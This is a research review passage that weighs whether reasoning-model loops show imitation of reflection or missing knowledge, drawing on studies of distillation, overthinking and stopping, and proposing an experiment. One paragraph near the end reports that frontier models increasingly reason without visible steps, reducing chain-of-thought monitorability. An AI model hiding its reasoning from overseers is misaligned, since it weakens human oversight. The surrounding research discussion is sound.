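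## Does looping show imitation rather than reasoning?

One explanation for loops is that weak models have copied the wording of reflection without learning when reflection helps. They write "Wait" or "Alternatively" because such words often appear at similar points in their training traces, then write them again when they have nothing new to add. On this view, capable models rarely loop because they have learned when to go back and when to stop. *Cognitive Flow* (Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2025) raises the same doubt about distillation, asking whether it passes on a teacher's way of reasoning or ends up "merely replicating the superficial appearance" of it.

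### What the two readings predict

A model has internalised a reasoning step if it has learned when the step is useful, and is imitating the step if it reproduces the wording without having learned this. The wording can be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at when the step appears and what follows it.

A model that has learned to check its work should write "Wait" more often after a mistake than after a correct step. The text that follows should usually change something, and the checks should stop once the answer is settled. A model that only imitates checking should write "Wait" about equally often in both cases, because it only reproduces how common the word is in its training traces. The text that follows will often repeat what it has already written.

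A model that imitates reasoning would therefore be expected to loop, but a model with good judgement can also loop when it lacks the knowledge it needs. The large Gemma 4 models that kept doubting the title of a television episode may have been right to doubt it if they could not recall the correct one.

### The same trace continued by student and teacher

In the most direct test so far, Pipis and colleagues had QwQ-32B and its student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, continue the student's looping traces. Besides I-7, they used Problem I-5 from the same contest, which amounts to counting the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22.

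On I-5, the student correctly works out that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, and so must those in the even positions. It then fixes the last digit, which is in an even position, but still requires the other three even positions to add up to 18. That would require the last digit to be 0, which is not available. After running into this contradiction several times, the student gets past it with a different mistake, assuming that all the digits add up to 36 minus the last digit. It then looks for sets of three digits that add up to 17. It finds all three sets, but rechecks them endlessly instead of counting them and moving on.

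For each place where the researchers cut the traces, these are the numbers of continuations, out of 50, that GPT-5 judged to make progress:

| Where the trace was cut | Temperature | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-7, before the final loop | 0.7 | 1 | 34 |
| I-7, before the final loop | 1.0 | 8 | 32 |
| I-5, first contradiction | 0.7 | 19 | 50 |
| I-5, first contradiction | 1.0 | 21 | 48 |
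| I-5, final loop | 0.7 | 10 | 34 |
| I-5, final loop | 1.0 | 27 | 42 |

The teacher does better from every starting point, and since both models start from the same text, its advantage cannot come from having written a better opening. But each test defines "progress" differently. On I-7, a continuation had to contain at least one idea from a list of key insights, which measures mathematical ability more than judgement about when to reflect. The first I-5 test is more relevant because the model had to find and correct a mistake. The student did so in about two fifths of its attempts. Under greedy decoding, it returned to the contradiction two or three more times and then found the mistake. A model that had copied only the wording of reflection should hardly ever find and correct the mistake.

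All five of the teacher's greedy continuations from the first contradiction reached the right answer, but none of those from the final loop got out. Pipis and colleagues suggest that the student's confused text may have led the teacher to loop too. If so, a model can use reflection well in one context and badly in another, even on the same problem.

The last test's results are also weaker evidence than they appear. GPT-5 counted a continuation as progress if it correctly completed the search for sets of three digits, but that search is based on the student's second mistake, so a continuation could pass and still lead to a wrong final answer. With only two traces and one automated grader, the test cannot settle the question.

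### Learning the form of a trace

A model can certainly learn the form of reflection without its function. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ-32B. They then repeated the training with traces they had damaged in various ways. These are the average scores on four sets of mathematics problems:

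| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

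Wrong answers and wrong numbers in the training traces did little harm until every digit was random, but breaking the logical order of the steps removed the whole benefit of the training. After training on shuffled traces, the model began over 92% of its responses with words such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. When the researchers deleted two thirds of the steps, the result was also imitation as defined above: the model used such words 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much text, but its accuracy was 53.5%, below the original's.

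However, the imitating model had 32 billion parameters. It imitated because of its training data, so imitation need not be a sign of a small model. The model trained on intact traces was the same size and learned something that the other could not learn from shuffled traces. The difference was not the vocabulary, since removing the reflection words lowered accuracy by only about three points. Li, Cao and colleagues report accuracy, response length and word counts for the damaged traces, which do not show whether the imitating models also looped more.

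The word counts for the model trained on intact traces give a rough test of whether it adjusts its reflection to the problem. It used 8 to 11 reflection words per 1,000 tokens on the three easier problem sets and about 16 on AIME 2024. A model that reflected at a fixed rate would not show this rise. But the model could be imitating the teacher's traces, which may also contain more reflection on harder problems, and a few loops full of "Wait" would raise the average too.

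The wording of a trace may be a poor guide to what a model is doing. *Beyond Semantics* (Stechly et al., 2025) found that even meaningless intermediate tokens can help a model reach a correct answer. Similarly, training the 32B model on the traces with 70% of their digits scrambled helped it solve more problems, even though those traces contain a great deal of false arithmetic.

How much a student model gains from good traces depends on what it could already do. Li, Cao and colleagues trained eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 17,000 traces, and most improved clearly. Llama-3.1-8B gained only marginally on a set of olympiad problems. Before this training, it had solved fewer than 10% of them, even when a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts was correct. Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B followed a similar pattern, so the limit does not depend on size alone.

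Long traces seem to help a model organise abilities it already has. A model without those abilities can still learn to write at length, which may be why *Through the Valley* found that small models often became less accurate after training on thousands of long examples. This finding is probably the best support for the claim that small models imitate. It also suggests that they do so because they have learned the teacher's habit of backtracking but lack the mathematical ability that makes it useful.

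Matos and colleagues looked for the difference in the order of reasoning steps. They used one language model to define types of step, such as calculation or conclusion, and another to label every step, then computed how often each type follows each other type. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, and its students had 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. On 748 mathematics questions from elementary to college level, the students could reproduce a style similar to the teacher's but diverged from it on the simpler problems. A student that copied a style without adapting it to the task might well behave this way.

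This comparison excludes loops, however. The researchers ignored transitions between steps of the same type, and when a model repeated itself until it exceeded its context window, they had it try again up to five times. If it still failed, they skipped the question. They used QwQ-32B as a control because it had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, not from DeepSeek-R1's traces. It failed on 11 of the 100 college questions, whereas R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had only learned to reproduce traces, failed on 6. The comparison is rough because the two models ran at different temperatures and at reduced precision, but it does not support the idea that a model loops because it learned by copying.

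### Long traces that lead nowhere

If a model cannot judge when more reflection is useful, its longest traces should mostly fail. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model from NVIDIA. On hard problems, it was right 88% of the time when it finished in under 2,000 tokens and 0.6% of the time when it wrote between 10,000 and 25,000.

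This contrast does not show that writing more made the answers worse, because models finish quickly on problems they find easy, and a response stuck in a loop is long because it is stuck. The researchers therefore also compared correct and incorrect traces of similar length, using 960 responses to AIME 2024 problems. Among the shortest fifth, incorrect traces recomputed already derived numbers 14.6 times per 100 words, and correct traces 4.9 times. In the next fifth, the rates were 9.9 and 5.2. The difference disappeared only in the longest traces.

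Expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "not sure", were about equally common in correct and incorrect traces, at roughly 0.5 per 100 words, as one would expect if the model writes them out of habit. But both kinds of trace can mix sound steps with mistakes, so the average over a whole trace is a rough measure. Counting how often the words appear directly after a mistake would be a better test.

Lee and colleagues also showed that a 4B model can learn to reflect more productively. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every token of a response gets the same credit or blame. Their method divides the response at each point where the model commits to an answer. If the model reaches the right answer and then abandons it, training encourages the first part and discourages the second. With this method, the model found and resolved 0.92 contradictions per correct trace, compared with 0.47 under a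 standard method.

Compared with an improved version of the standard method, their method reduced the number of times the model abandoned its approach from 1.80 to 1.07 per trace, while traces stayed nearly the same length. Average accuracy on four sets of problems rose only from 58.1% to 59.5%, and on AIME 2025 it fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. A model can therefore use reflection better without being larger, although here it did not solve many more problems.

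Loops can also appear on tasks without the hard steps found in contest mathematics. Mofakhami and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B reason in the language of the prompt by starting its trace with a phrase in that language. Across the models and tests they compared, longer traces were more repetitive. Qwen3.5-4B's repetition was often a doom loop, and it was worst on instruction following and open-ended writing, where the model's answers were also weak. The forced opening may have contributed, because it put the model in a situation that was rare in its training.

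The paper's own model, Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, has 3.35 billion parameters and learned to reason only by imitating traces written by a larger model, many of them translated, without any reinforcement learning. It repeated itself much less than Qwen3.5-4B and used fewer than 2,000 reasoning tokens on average. But on advanced mathematics in languages other than English, it scored 11.1%, compared with 27.6% for Qwen3.5-4B with the forced opening, so loop rates cannot serve as a measure of how well a model reasons.

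### Capable models also go back over their work

If capable models had fully learned when to reflect, they should stop after a successful check, but DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, often continues. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* calls this repeated reconsideration of the same point "rumination". In one example problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and the model has to find the total number of bolts. It gets the correct answer of three almost at once, then repeatedly checks whether "half that much" could mean something else.

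In another example, DeepSeek-R1 has to count the ways eight people can sit round a table if three of them want to sit together. It first finds the correct answer, 720. It then tries another method and gets 240, because it counts only the seatings in which one particular person of the three is in the middle. It compares the two results, returns to the second method many steps later, gets 240 again, and later gets 480. Comparing two methods is sensible, but the model does not identify the mistake in the second one.

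*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* measures rumination by the share of five-word sequences that repeat earlier ones and by how varied the vocabulary is. As mathematics problems got harder, DeepSeek-R1 repeated itself more and used a less varied vocabulary. Most of this rumination eventually stops, so it does not raise the loop rate, but it shows that the largest model in the DeepSeek-R1 family shares the habit that turns into loops in the smaller models trained on its outputs. The researchers add that DeepSeek-R1 itself learned partly from filtered and corrected traces, so some of its seemingly human habits may also come from its training examples.

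Returning to earlier kinds of step is even more common in models that reason well. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) sorted the steps in models' traces into 200 groups by the models' internal state, and counted a cycle whenever a trace returned to a group it had left. On AIME 2024, 93% of traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B contained a cycle, compared with 33% of those by Qwen2.5-32B, which had no reasoning training. On easy school problems, the figures were 61% and 13%. Among the distilled models, from 1.5B to 32B, cycles were most common at 14B, so their frequency does not steadily rise or fall with size.

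Minegishi and colleagues believe that these cycles help the models reason. Part of the difference may be due to length, since a longer trace has more chances to return to one of the 200 groups. Returning to a group also may not repeat a step, because one group might contain all additions. The researchers excluded immediate repeats, so their count omits the plainest loops. Duan and colleagues used a similar grouping and found cycles at the start of loops. Cycles can therefore accompany both successful reasoning and the beginning of a failure, and we can distinguish the two only by the content of the steps.

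Models of different sizes also behave similarly after they reach an answer. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) measures where in a trace the correct answer first appears. According to The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution*, more than half of each model's correct responses to 500 mathematics problems continued past that point. The three models tested included Qwen3-8B and a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

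The same study offers evidence that the models had learned when to stop. The researchers generated several lines of reasoning at once and kept those with the highest average probability over the whole text. These were shorter and more often correct, and at their end the marker that closes the reasoning was consistently the most probable next token. After the researchers added such responses to reinforcement learning, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's usage fell from 3,871 to 2,141 tokens per response, and its accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93%. Some of what looks like missing judgement in a small model may therefore come from choosing one token at a time. This applies to problems the model can solve, because stopping at the right moment does not help a model that has no answer yet.

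*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified one trigger for excessive checking. The study made DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answer questions without reasoning, then compared these first guesses with the models' reasoned answers. When the two were further apart, the responses were 21% to 43% longer on average. On AIME 2024, the models' most common first guess was almost never right, so a conflict with it is very weak evidence that the reasoned answer is wrong.

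To test the cause, the researchers deleted the question from the 14B model's context as soon as it reached an answer. The model then wrote 31% to 53% less text after that point. Accuracy hardly changed on easy tasks, and on AIME 2025 it rose from 36.7% to 46.7% (11 to 14 of 30 problems). Dang and colleagues attribute such gains largely to responses that had previously ended up repeating the same text verbatim without stopping.

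These results fit neither reading neatly. The amount of checking depends on a conflict between two answers, so the models do not write "Wait" at random. But that conflict is a poor signal, and models with 14 billion and 671 billion parameters both respond to it. In the loops that disappeared when the question was removed, the model had already reached an answer, so a missing step did not cause them.

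"Internalise" can also mean solving a problem without writing the steps down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A model that can work out a hard step before writing it has less need to search for that step in its written reasoning. Capable models might therefore loop less even if they were no better at judging when written reflection helps.

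### How well the argument holds up

A model can reproduce reflection without using it, as the model trained on shuffled traces plainly did. But the argument is wrong to treat a loop as proof of imitation. Proposition 3.1 implies that a learner that understands most of a problem but cannot find one hard step will also loop if going back is common in its training data. OpenThinker3-1.5B looks like such a learner on I-7, where it starts correctly but lacks one key idea. Its loop is stronger evidence of a missing step than of imitation.

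The two readings partly overlap at the hard step. The learner in the proposition goes back at the rate found in its training data, whatever the problem, so at that point it imitates by the definition used here. A few lines earlier, the same learner may have responded correctly to the details of the problem. Asking which steps a model imitates is therefore more useful than dividing models into imitators and reasoners. Small models probably have more steps that they can only imitate, which would help explain their higher loop rates. The teacher's failure in the final loop on I-5 suggests that larger models have some too.

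Some loops come closer to pure imitation. The Phi-4 reasoning models can repeatedly state an answer they have already found, even though no mathematical step is missing. But most loops in Liquid AI's 2.6B model did not begin with text that looked like reflection.

The absence of loops is even weaker evidence about reasoning. FTPO removed nearly all loops from the smallest Jais 3 model without training it on any worked solutions. A larger model can also avoid a loop by generating a plausible but false step. In either case, the trace looks more like competent reasoning, but the model may still be unable to solve the problem.

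### An experiment to separate the two readings

Pipis and colleagues changed the model and kept the text the same. Researchers could separate the two interpretations by keeping the same model and supplying the missing step. They would need models of several sizes from one family, all trained the same way, and problems that each model solves about half the time. They would cut each looping trace shortly before the first repeated passage, before self-reinforcement sets in.

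One group of continuations would begin with the step the model had failed to find. For I-7, this could be "No two of the letters H to L may share a pair." Another group would begin with a true but useless sentence of the same length, because any interruption might break a loop. A model that lacked only the step should reach the correct final answer much more often after the useful sentence than after the useless one, while an imitating model should keep restating the problem after either.

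This would test knowledge, but not whether the model can judge when to reflect. To test that, the researchers could insert a mistake into half of a set of sound traces and count how often the model goes back and corrects the right line. If the model is imitating reflection, it should write "Wait" about as often with the mistake as without it. If small models responded to the mistake as large ones do but needed the missing step more often, the difference in loop rates would mainly reflect what they know. If they wrote "Wait" equally often in both halves and made no use of the missing step, the case for imitation would be strong. Repeating both tests after FTPO would show whether the training had changed either ability or had only removed the loops.
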